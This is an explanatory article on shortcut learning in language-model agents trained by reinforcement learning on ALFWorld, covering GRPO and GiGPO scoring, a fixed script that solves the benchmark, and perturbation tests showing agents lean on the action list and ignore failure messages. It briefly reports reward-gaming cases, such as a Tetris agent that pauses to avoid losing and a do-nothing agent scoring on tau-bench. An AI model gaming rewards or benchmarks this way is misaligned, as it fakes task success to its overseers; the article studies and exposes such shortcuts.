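# Shortcut learning and out-of-distribution failure in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning on text games

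## Text games, reinforcement learning and shortcuts

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a text observation and writes an action until its task ends. Researchers often train such agents on text games, which are simulated worlds where observations and actions are short pieces of English. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games and training makes the actions it took in successful games more likely. Shortcut learning is a known problem with this method. The model learns a rule that earns the reward instead of the ability its designers intended, and the rule fails when conditions change.

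ALFWorld, a collection of simulated household chores, is a standard game for this work. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used reinforcement learning to raise the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 14.8% with prompting alone to 90.8%. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, then ran the released agent on 134 games in rooms it had not seen in training, and it solved 123 (91.8%). They ran the same games again with every observation in the prompt blanked out, which left the agent with little more than its task, its last two actions and a list of the actions currently allowed. It still solved 100 (74.6%). An agent that completes nine chores in ten may therefore be making little use of what it sees, and this can't be detected from its success rate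 alone.

### ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) takes its tasks from ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot does housework in three-dimensional rooms, and rebuilds each scene as a text game. The 120 rooms are divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The agent walks between receptacles such as drawers, fridges and tables. It can open and close them, take objects and put them down, and switch on a lamp. It can also heat, cool or clean an object at the right appliance. Every game belongs to one of six task types.

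| Task type | Example of a goal | Training games | Seen games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | clean the knife and put in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | heat a mug and put on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
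| Pick Two & Place | put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In one of the paper's sample episodes, the goal is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin. The opening text lists every receptacle in the bathroom but not their contents. The player goes to drawer 5, opens it, finds only a candle and closes it. The countertop holds two cloths, a soap bottle and another candle. The player takes cloth 1, cleans it at the sink basin and puts it in the bathtub basin, and the game displays "You won!" The record of these observations and actions is the episode's trajectory.

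The game replies "Nothing happens." without giving a reason, whether an action failed or changed nothing. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent that always picks its most likely command tends to repeat the one that just failed, so they added a search over alternative commands. Without that search, success on the seen games fell by 21 percentage points.

The reward is usually binary. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so it gets no reward for just finding or washing the cloth. Feng and colleagues give 10 instead of 1 and subtract 0.1 for an invalid action. They stop an episode after 50 steps, as the original paper did, while *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) allows only 30. Success rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable. The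 reported size of the benchmark also varies. In *STAPO* (2026), Qi, Liang and colleagues count 3,827 task instances, the sum of the three sets in the table, while Feng and colleagues count 4,639.

The seen and unseen validation sets are named for whether their rooms appear in the training games. A seen game repeats a combination of task type, object, receptacle and room from training, but the objects differ in location, number and appearance. An unseen game always takes place in a new room with a new layout, although the pairing of object and receptacle may be familiar from training.

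Set-ups also differ, less conspicuously, in what the prompt contains. At every step, Feng and colleagues show the agent a list of all the actions that the game will currently accept. In their example, the agent has to clean a mug and is standing at a dining table that holds a cup, a plate, a potato and four other things. The list contains a "take" action for each of the seven objects, along with "go to" actions for the receptacles in the room. It therefore repeats information about the objects within reach that is already in the observation. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses ALFWorld both with and without the list. Without it, the prompt gives only general forms, such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", and the agent has to supply the names.

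In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues first trained agents to choose from candidate commands supplied by the game engine. These agents quickly overfitted, without learning what objects are for or what order actions must follow, and scored zero when moved to the three-dimensional simulator. An agent that received neither text nor image feedback also scored zero there, and Shridhar and colleagues concluded that memorizing action sequences was not a feasible strategy. That conclusion holds for an agent with no input but not for one with very little, since Chen and Chen's fixed script, which checks at each stop only whether the target object is there, solves all 134 unseen games.

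### How reinforcement learning scores an episode

Reinforcement learning failed on ALFWorld at first because Shridhar and colleagues' agent had to compose its commands word by word. They put the chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. They instead trained agents to imitate a rule-based expert, and their best single agent for all six task types solved about 40% of the seen games. Pretrained language models removed this obstacle because they can write sensible commands from the start. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded responses, has since brought models of seven billion parameters to success rates between 70% and 90%, according to Chen and Chen, and reinforcement learning now achieves higher rates.

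Much of this work builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older method PPO trains a second network to predict how well an attempt should go, and then compares the actual result with the prediction. GRPO does without that network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the standard of comparison. In ALFWorld the group consists of N episodes of one game, all from the same starting state. If episode i earns the total reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

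$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_N)}$$

Suppose 6 of 8 episodes succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433, about +0.58, and each failure gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433, about −1.73. A reward of 10 for success instead of 1 would give the same values, because the factor of 10 cancels. The same calculation gives the following values for other groups.

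| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome gets the larger score. Feng and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation can give very easy and very hard tasks too much influence on training. When they left the division out, results improved on some of the harder tasks and changed little elsewhere.

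Training then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. In the form that Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give for agents, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

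Here T is the number of steps, and ρ is the probability of an action under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the copy that played the episode. Clipping removes the incentive to push ρ much beyond 1 ± ε in a single update. The last term, with weight β, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

The formula gives each episode a single advantage, so every action in the episode gets the same score, and so does the chain of thought, the reasoning text that Feng and colleagues' prompt requires before each action. If the cloth episode had been one of the six successes, the pointless visit to drawer 5 would have received an advantage of +0.58, the same as washing the cloth. The agent also gets the same reward for finishing the task whether it learned about the cloth on the countertop from the observation or picked "take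 cloth 1" off the action list.

When all eight episodes succeed or all fail, every numerator is zero, so the game contributes no reward signal and only the drift penalty still affects what the model writes. The standard deviation is also zero, which is why Qi and colleagues, for example, add a small constant to the denominator. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which concerns mathematical reasoning, uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure.

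GiGPO, Feng and colleagues' method, also compares single steps. It finds states that recur within a group's episodes, collects the actions the agent took from each state, and scores each action by comparing its discounted later reward with the others'. It adds this step score to the episode score, so a detour can score lower than a direct move even within a successful episode.

With the seven-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 77.6% on ALFWorld and GiGPO reached 90.8%. Newer methods have scored higher. Qi and colleagues report 96.9% with a model of the same size, and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1%.

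Such a figure comes from a modest amount of training. Feng and colleagues ran 150 iterations, each with 16 groups of 8 episodes, which makes 19,200 episodes but only 2,400 groups. ALFWorld has 3,553 training games, so on average each game came up in less than one group. The agent therefore had little opportunity to memorize individual games, but plenty to learn whatever they have in common.

### Shortcuts and action templates

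In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classify the rules a model might learn by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails when the test data differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works in all three cases.

Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Testing it on more pictures with the old arrangement would never have exposed this. They also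 describe an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

In ALFWorld, the obvious candidate for a shortcut is an action template, a fixed sequence of actions for a task type in which only the names of objects and places change. For Clean & Place, the template is "find, take, clean, place". The same sequence works for putting a clean cloth in the bathtub basin and for putting a clean bowl in a cabinet. Templates are easy to apply because ALFWorld uses only two phrasings for the training goals of each task type.

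A competent agent would also mostly follow such a sequence, and ALFWorld's own rule-based expert splits a task into this kind of list. But a competent agent cleans the cloth because the goal requires a clean one, and moves on once the game has confirmed the cleaning, while an agent running a template may clean because cleaning comes after taking. In an ordinary game, the two can take identical actions unless the cleaning fails and the template-following agent doesn't notice, or a new instruction describes a different task in familiar words.

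Geirhos and colleagues admit that which solution counts as the intended one is partly a matter of choice. If an agent will always have an accurate action list, its user may see nothing wrong with it reading the list and skipping the description. Chen and Chen themselves warn against dismissing agents whose use of the list is harmless in deployment. This objection is fair, and it means that calling a behavior a "shortcut" is not very informative without specifying which conditions might change.

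### What "out-of-distribution" can mean

Researchers call test data out-of-distribution when they differ from the training data, but the size of the difference varies enormously.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The game | the cloth lies in a drawer instead of on the countertop | rooms, task types, interface |
| The room | a bathroom that no training game used | task types, interface |
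| The task type | an agent that never trained on Cool & Place has to cool something | available commands, kind of world |
| The interface | the action list disappears or contains false entries | rooms, task types |
| The environment | an agent from ALFWorld has to shop online | little beyond acting through text |

Shridhar and colleagues count new games in known rooms as in-distribution and new rooms as out-of-distribution, and later ALFWorld papers have largely kept this usage. But new rooms are not reliably harder. The agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained only on Cool & Place games solved 60% of the 25 such games in known rooms and 100% of the 21 in new rooms. With so few games, the exact gap is unreliable.

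A good score under one kind of change is weak evidence of how an agent will do under others. Holding out a task type can be a hard test even when the new type resembles an old one. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Pick, Look, Clean and Heat tasks solved only 58.1% of Cool tasks and 36.0% of Pick Two tasks, although cooling an object follows the same plan as heating it, with a fridge in place of the microwave. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the six task types into three levels of difficulty, then trains on one level and tests on the others while keeping the available commands fixed. Part of what the agent learned should still carry over, because the levels share sub-goals. Every task, for example, begins with finding an object.

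Changes to the interface keep the task the same but change how the agent gets information about it. Chen and Chen added false "take" actions for the target object to the action list at every receptacle, and the GiGPO agent's success rate on the unseen games fell from 91.8% to 83.6%. They caution that an agent may do worse with such a list simply because it never saw one in training, which is a different problem from not reading the observation.

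The widest gap between training and testing comes from changing the environment. Liu and colleagues use "cross-domain" only for this change, and would still count a move from one shopping site to another as in-domain. They trained agents on one of four environments (ALFWorld, the online shop WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld) and tested them on the other three. In their preliminary experiments, success rose in the training environment as reinforcement learning went on, but fell in the other three.

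## A fixed script that solves ALFWorld, and what trained agents read

Chen and Chen wrote their fixed script to find out how little an agent must observe to win at ALFWorld. They then altered the prompts given to six language models, four of them trained by reinforcement learning, to see which parts affect the models' actions.

### The Patrol script

The script, Patrol, uses no language model. The only information it uses from the training games is a table of how often each class of object is found in each class of receptacle. One of the unseen games has the task "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet", and Patrol plays it as follows.

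1. It ranks the receptacles in the room by how often bowls lie in receptacles of that class in the training games. In this game the search starts with the cabinets.
2. It goes to cabinet 6 and checks one fact, whether a bowl is there. There is none, so it goes on to cabinet 5 and then to cabinet 4, opening whatever is closed.
3. Cabinet 4 holds a bowl. Patrol stops searching and runs the action template for cleaning tasks: take the bowl, clean it, put it in a cabinet.

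The episode takes ten steps. The only parts of the game's output that affect what Patrol does are the yes-or-no answer at each stop and whether a door needs opening. The script doesn't check whether the bowl came out of the cabinet or whether the cleaning worked. For other task types, it searches the same way but uses a different template to heat or cool the object, or to switch on a lamp.

Patrol solves all 134 unseen games and 138 of the 140 seen games, in an average of 9.7 and 11.4 steps respectively. ALFWorld's own rule-based expert solves 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones, although it can read the game's internal state. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the expert separately with a limit of 60 steps and got nearly the same result, with 122 unseen and 116 seen games solved. The expert also uses a table of usual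 places to order its search, so Patrol's table isn't an unusual advantage.

Patrol fails two games because of oddities in their layouts. In one, the ladle is on the dining table, which is also where it has to go, and the table comes after 27 cabinets in Patrol's search order. In the other, the missing CDs are on a desk, but the game treats this desk and the drawer Patrol has reached as one location, so the command "go to desk 1" produces "Nothing happens." and Patrol never inspects the desk.

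ALFWorld is still not trivial. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a policy that picked commands at random from the action list solved one of the 134 unseen games. They also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each listed option without writing any reasoning. Jev solved 42 games (31%) with no training on ALFWorld. It was good at recognizing objects it needed, and 96% of its choices were acceptable at steps where the expert took, cleaned or put down an object. But only 43% were acceptable when the right move was to a place that the task doesn't mention, such as the sink. For example, when Jev was holding a butterknife that it had to wash before putting it in a drawer, it went straight to the drawer.

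Patrol's template supplies the step that Jev missed. Much of the difficulty of ALFWorld is knowing where to look and in what order to act, and this knowledge carries over from one game to the next. An agent can learn it over thousands of training episodes without becoming much better at reading. Chen and Chen point out that the search order works so well because object placements are similar across ALFWorld's rooms, and that a less regular benchmark would need a weaker script as its reference.

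### The action list as a second source

Even the one fact Patrol needs at each stop could come from the prompt's list of "admissible actions" instead of the observation. The training prompt in langfeng01's model card for the seven-billion-parameter GiGPO agent, *GiGPO-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-ALFWorld*, puts this list directly after the current observation. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses almost the same wording, so the format is still in use.

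At cabinet 4, the observation mentions bowl 1 and the list contains "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4". At cabinet 5, the observation mentions no bowl and the list has no such entry. The game accepts a "take" action only for an object that is there, so Patrol can check for the object using the list alone. Chen and Chen wrote a second version of the script that reads only the list, and it also solves every unseen game, along with 97.1% of the seen ones.

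The list also reflects the agent's progress. An action for cleaning the bowl appears only when the agent has the bowl and is at a sink. If that action is missing at a sink, the agent can learn that an earlier "take" failed, even if it ignored the game's reply.

When Chen and Chen deleted the list, every agent solved zero games, partly because of spelling. The GiGPO agent wrote "go to coffee table 1" where the game expects "coffeetable 1". The list supplies the exact names as well as the facts, so removing it can't measure perception, and Chen and Chen didn't use the result that way. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* found a similar dependence in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before further training, the model solved 11.48% of attempts with the list and 0.02% without it, and 98% of its steps without the list executed no action. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for predicting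 the next observation, it solved 37.30% with the list and 8.95% without it.

### An earlier experiment with scrambled text

Before language-model agents existed, researchers already had doubts about what text-game agents read. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) used reinforcement learning to train DRRN, a small neural network that estimates the value of each command in a list of valid ones, on 12 text adventures, including *Zork I*. For comparison, they trained another version in which they replaced each observation and each command with its own fixed random vector. The network therefore received unrelated inputs for two descriptions that differed by a single word.

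The scrambled version did at least as well as the version that read English, with an average final score of 25% of the maximum against 21%. It scored lower on only one game, *Zork I* (35.5 points against 39.4), and scored nearly twice as high on *Pentari* (51.9 against 26.5).

Scrambling removes the meaning of a text but leaves it recognizable. Yao and colleagues' DRRN agent used the scrambled observations as labels to tell situations apart, and it learned which command had earned reward in each. This was enough because training and scoring used the same game. When they instead cut each observation down to the name of the current location, which made different situations look the same, the average final score fell to 12%.

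Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) qualified the result in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*. On six of these adventures, an agent given both ordinary text and a random code for what it had learned so far about the map did better than one given ordinary text alone. But when they removed the part that reads text, the agent kept only 58% of its score. Meaning helps when there are too many situations and commands to memorize each one.

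Yao and colleagues also noticed that a list of valid commands can reveal facts about the game. For example, if "unlock box" is valid, there must be a locked box. They advised researchers to make agents write their own commands and to test them on games they had not trained on. ALFWorld does test agents on new games, which rules out memorizing whole situations as DRRN did. But the usual prompt still includes the list, and a habit such as "take the bowl when that command is listed" works as well in a new room as in an old one.

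### The LOOKOUT tests

Chen and Chen's tests, called LOOKOUT, cover the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and four public checkpoints trained from them by reinforcement learning. Three of the checkpoints have 1.5 billion parameters and were trained with one method each: PPO, GRPO and GiGPO. The fourth, called "GiGPO-7B" below, has 7 billion parameters and was trained with GiGPO. None of the trained agents came from supervised fine-tuning, and Chen and Chen warn that agents trained that way may read their input differently.

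Some of the tests let the agent play complete games, up to 50 steps, under altered conditions:

- In the blind test, every observation in the prompt is empty, including those in the two-step history. The action list stays accurate.
- In the decoy test, the list offers false "take" actions for the target at every receptacle. The observation stays accurate.
- In the silent-failure test, each valid manipulation, such as taking or cleaning an object, has a 30% chance of changing nothing. The game then replies "Nothing happens."
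- In the hint tests, the task text names a receptacle that holds the target (a true hint) or one that doesn't (a false hint).

Success rates on the 134 unseen games were as follows, in percent.

| Agent | Normal | Blind | Decoys | Blind and decoys | True hint | False hint | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no RL | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5B, PPO | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 73.9 | 34.3 | 41.8 |
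| 1.5B, GRPO | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 77.6 | 38.8 | 52.2 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 91.8 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| 7B, no RL | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 36.6 | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 99.3 | 64.9 | 87.3 |

GiGPO-7B loses 17 points without observations and 8 points with a misleading list, but 68 points with both changes together, so it can largely make up for the loss of one source by using the other. An agent that used only the list would have lost nothing in the blind test and most of its score in the decoy test. The list-reading version of Patrol falls from 100% to 18.7% when decoys appear, while the version that reads the observation stays at 100%. With both sources degraded, GiGPO-7B scores 23.9%, close to the list-reading script's 18.7%.

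The smaller agents depend on their observations to very different degrees. In the blind test, the GRPO agent kept less than a third of its normal success rate, the PPO agent half and the GiGPO agent two thirds. GiGPO-7B kept about four fifths. The agent with the best normal score also lost the smallest share of it, and a ranking by success rate doesn't show how little that agent relies on its observations.

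The false hint hurt GiGPO-7B more than removing all its observations did. In every unseen game, the agent went first to the receptacle named in the hint. That was reasonable, and a wasted trip should use only a step or two out of 50. Yet success fell by 26.9 points, which suggests that the agent often failed to resume an effective search after finding nothing. Chen and Chen conclude that what the agent is told overrides its learned search order.

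### Measuring the response to a single edit

A complete game mixes many decisions, so Chen and Chen also tested single steps. They took 1,376 states from games that ALFWorld's expert had solved and changed one fact in each, so that a different action became correct. The edits were of four kinds:

- adding the target object where there was none
- removing it from where the expert took it
- showing a closed receptacle as open and empty
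- replacing the report of a successful manipulation with "Nothing happens."

They made each edit in the observation alone, in the action list alone, or in both, and drew eight answers from the agent for every prompt. The responsiveness to an edit is

$$R = \sigma\,(p_{\text{edited}} - p_{\text{original}})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent chooses the action the edit should affect, measured first with the edited prompt and then with the original. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make that action more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. An agent that fully follows the edit scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

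Suppose an agent is at cabinet 4, where the bowl is, and takes the bowl in all eight samples, so the probability is 1. When the bowl is deleted from the observation but not from the list, the agent still takes it in five of eight samples. The edit should have made taking the bowl less likely, so R = −(0.625 − 1) = 0.375. If the agent takes the bowl in six samples when only the list entry is missing, R is 0.25. If it takes the bowl in one sample when both are missing, R is 0.875. These invented numbers describe an agent that uses both sources and stops taking the bowl in most samples only when it is missing from both.

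The real averages have much the same pattern.

| Agent | Observation edited | List edited | Both edited | Both edited, failure reports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, PPO | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

GiGPO-7B responds more to the observation than to the list, and the smaller GiGPO agent does the reverse. As a control, Chen and Chen added unrelated objects or reordered the list, which changed GiGPO-7B's choices about as much as sampling again did. The agent therefore isn't just reacting to any unfamiliar prompt.

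The most lopsided result is in the last column, for failure reports. The first three columns average over all four kinds of edit. If the kinds count equally, GiGPO-7B's 0.69 combines 0.03 for failure reports with an average of about 0.91 for the other three. The agent nearly always acts on what both sources show about whether an object is there or a door is open, but when both show that its last action failed, it carries on as if the action had worked.

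### Late recovery from silent failures

GiGPO-7B's score of 87.3% under silent failures seems to contradict this. Patrol, which never checks what its actions did, fell to 33.6% in the same test. That is about the expected rate, since a cleaning task needs three manipulations (take, clean, put) and each works with probability 0.7, so all three work 34% of the time. A version of Patrol that repeats any action answered with "Nothing happens." returned to 100%. An agent that scores 87.3% must be recovering from most of its failures somehow.

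GiGPO-7B does recover from actions that silently fail, but seldom by reading the reply. It retried the action in 13 of 403 such cases, or 3%. Chen and Chen found that it detects the failure later, when the next manipulation isn't available. In the bowl task, the agent would try to take the bowl, receive "Nothing happens." and walk to the sink anyway. The list of available actions there doesn't include cleaning a bowl, because the agent isn't holding one, so it has to go back.

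This adds 7.4 steps per episode, compared with 1.7 for the checking version of Patrol. The limit is 50 steps, so there is usually time for the detour, and it barely affects the success rate. Noticing late could be as bad as not noticing in a setting where a mistake can't be undone or where nothing blocks the next action.

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, observed the opposite error in a 1.5-billion-parameter agent they trained with GiGPO. In one episode it repeated an invalid action until it ran out of steps, receiving the same failure message each time. Across all its ALFWorld games, 45% of its steps repeated an earlier action or produced an observation it had already seen. The two results are compatible because retrying is right after a random slip but useless when the action is impossible, and neither agent uses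 the failure message to decide what to do next.

Dupty and colleagues also showed that the reward can change this. They trained two PPO agents identically for 100 training steps, except that one lost a fortieth of the success reward whenever an observation repeated an earlier one in the episode. On unseen games, the penalized agent followed an invalid action with a valid one 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the other agent. After its first invalid action in an episode, it made an average of 5.1 more, compared with 10.1 for the other agent.

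### Objections to the evidence

Patrol shows that a fixed script can solve ALFWorld, but it isn't evidence of how any trained agent does so. Similarly, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some tasks count as solved if the database stays unchanged. This doesn't mean that agents with good scores there do nothing. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that benchmark developers should make shortcuts impossible, since this is much easier than checking every agent for them.

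The case against GiGPO-7B therefore rests on LOOKOUT, which shows that the agent can finish three quarters of the games without observations and mostly ignores failure reports. These results don't show that the agent is a copy of Patrol. It keeps working despite decoys that ruin the list-reading script and silent failures that ruin the script without checks.

Chen and Chen caution that the agents never saw decoy lists in training. The same caution applies to silent failures and to the false hint, since the training prompt contains no hints. This objection is strong wherever a score falls, but it can't explain the blind result, where success drops surprisingly little even though empty observations are also unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity could only have made the agent look more dependent on its observations than it is.

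The objection comes close to explaining why agents ignore failure reports. In normal ALFWorld, an action from the list takes effect, so an agent that sticks to the list gains nothing by checking whether its action worked. Training under other conditions might teach it to check. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested agents on ALFWorld variants with changed object locations, changed preconditions and added distractor objects. The highest success rate and the smallest decline came from the agent whose GRPO training alternated exploration with ordinary tasks and which also explored before acting. Chen and Chen propose fine-tuning a control agent on perturbed games, which would show whether agents fail because they cannot perceive the changes or because they were not exposed to them in training.

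Every agent played each game once, always choosing its most likely output. With 134 games, the standard error of a success rate near 90% is about 2.5 points. GiGPO-7B's drop under silent failures was six games, which could be noise. The drops in the blind and false-hint tests are too large to be noise, and they also appear in the seen games, where the success rate fell from 97.1% to 78.6% in the blind test and to 71.4% in the false-hint test.

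Comparisons between training methods are much less reliable, because there is only one checkpoint per method. The 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO agent solved 60.5% of the unseen games and 64.3% of the seen ones, while Feng and colleagues reported an average of 72.8% over three training runs with a model of that size. The GRPO agent's unusual attention to failure reports may be specific to this checkpoint rather than a result of GRPO training.

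The agents are also small by current standards. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested larger models, including gpt-oss-120b, on benchmarks of computer tasks in which they had planted complete solutions. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. This is less direct evidence than LOOKOUT, since an agent might avoid the command because using it looks like cheating. Still, it suggests that larger models can also see a relevant observation and not act on it.

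Reading the list of available commands does no harm where the list is always accurate, and Yang and colleagues deliberately added information to it. For each command, their program ran a copy of the game and recorded what the command would reveal and which commands it would make possible. With this information, Jev's success rate rose from 31% to 87% without any training.

But the list exists only because a game engine tracks the complete state of the world. In the three-dimensional simulator, Shridhar and colleagues found such a list hard to produce without handcrafted rules. They also tried filling command templates with the names of objects and places, but this sometimes produced thousands of candidates at a single step.

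## Training and validation curves within one environment

LOOKOUT examined agents after training. Researchers can find out when an agent stops learning anything general by saving checkpoints (copies of the model) during training and comparing each checkpoint's success on training and validation tasks. The two curves usually rise together at first. After that, they can follow one of three patterns.

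| Shape | Training success | Validation success | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | keeps rising | levels off | the agent gets more reliable on familiar tasks only |
| Decline | keeps rising | falls | later training damages something that new tasks need |
| Crash | falls | falls | the training process has broken down |

When the training and validation tasks come from one environment, comparing their curves reveals overfitting well but shortcuts poorly. An agent that gradually learned to act like Patrol, the fixed script, would produce two high, nearly identical curves. ALFWorld's validation games share task types, an action list and most of the usual object placements with the training games, so a rule that relies on these works on both.

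### A plateau in mathematics

The clearest plateau in validation success comes from training on mathematics problems rather than text games. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the set, with eight attempts at each problem. Over the first five epochs, success rose on both the training problems and the held-out MATH-500 problems used for validation. After that, training success climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while validation success stayed at around 72%.

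Over the run, the share of training weight on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Most of the later training therefore went into problems on which the model had little left to gain. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, meaning continued training on a problem after it has stopped improving the measure of interest.

Whether a problem is overtrained depends on the measure. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

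$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, so *p* is about 1/8. Its Pass@1 is about 12.5%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but its Pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. More training on this problem cannot noticeably raise Pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on solutions the model already favors. Between epochs 5 and 20, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

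One success in eight attempts gives only a rough estimate of *p*. A problem with a true *p* of 1% produces at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, and its Pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. But an experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the general account. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

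It's unclear how far this applies to ALFWorld. The mathematics plateau began after five passes through the training set, which in ALFWorld would take about 1,110 iterations of 16 games. Feng and colleagues ran 150 iterations, less than one full pass. That is too short for a plateau caused by repeating the same games, although one caused by repeating the same six task types might still develop.

### ALFWorld success during training

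Dupty and colleagues recorded training and validation success for their two PPO agents, one of which lost reward for repeated observations.

| Training step | No penalty: training | No penalty: validation | Penalty: training | Penalty: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.4% | 15% | 11.4% | 19% |
| 50 | 21.3% | 28% | 20.7% | 32% |
| 100 | 41.9% | 45% | 49.3% | 57% |

All four curves rise. Validation success is higher than training success partly because each training figure averages the ten steps up to that point and so lags. These runs stop well short of the 90% success that fully trained agents reach, so they can't show whether validation success would have leveled off later.

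Most of the available figures that separate known rooms from new ones come from the end of a training run. In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on all of ALFWorld's seen and unseen games. They trained their supervised agents on 200 successful trajectories from a stronger model and their reinforcement-learning agents with GRPO. In the table below, Dupty and colleagues' results are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the last row is for the GiGPO agent that Chen and Chen tested.

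| Model | Training | Known rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | supervised | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 74.3% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | supervised | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 91.4% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GiGPO | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PPO with penalty | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GiGPO | 97.1% | 91.8% |

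Training with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make agents do worse in new rooms than in known ones. Lei and colleagues' GRPO agents show almost no gap, while both GiGPO agents score five or six points lower in new rooms. The models and set-ups also differ, so the table can't show that GiGPO causes the drop.

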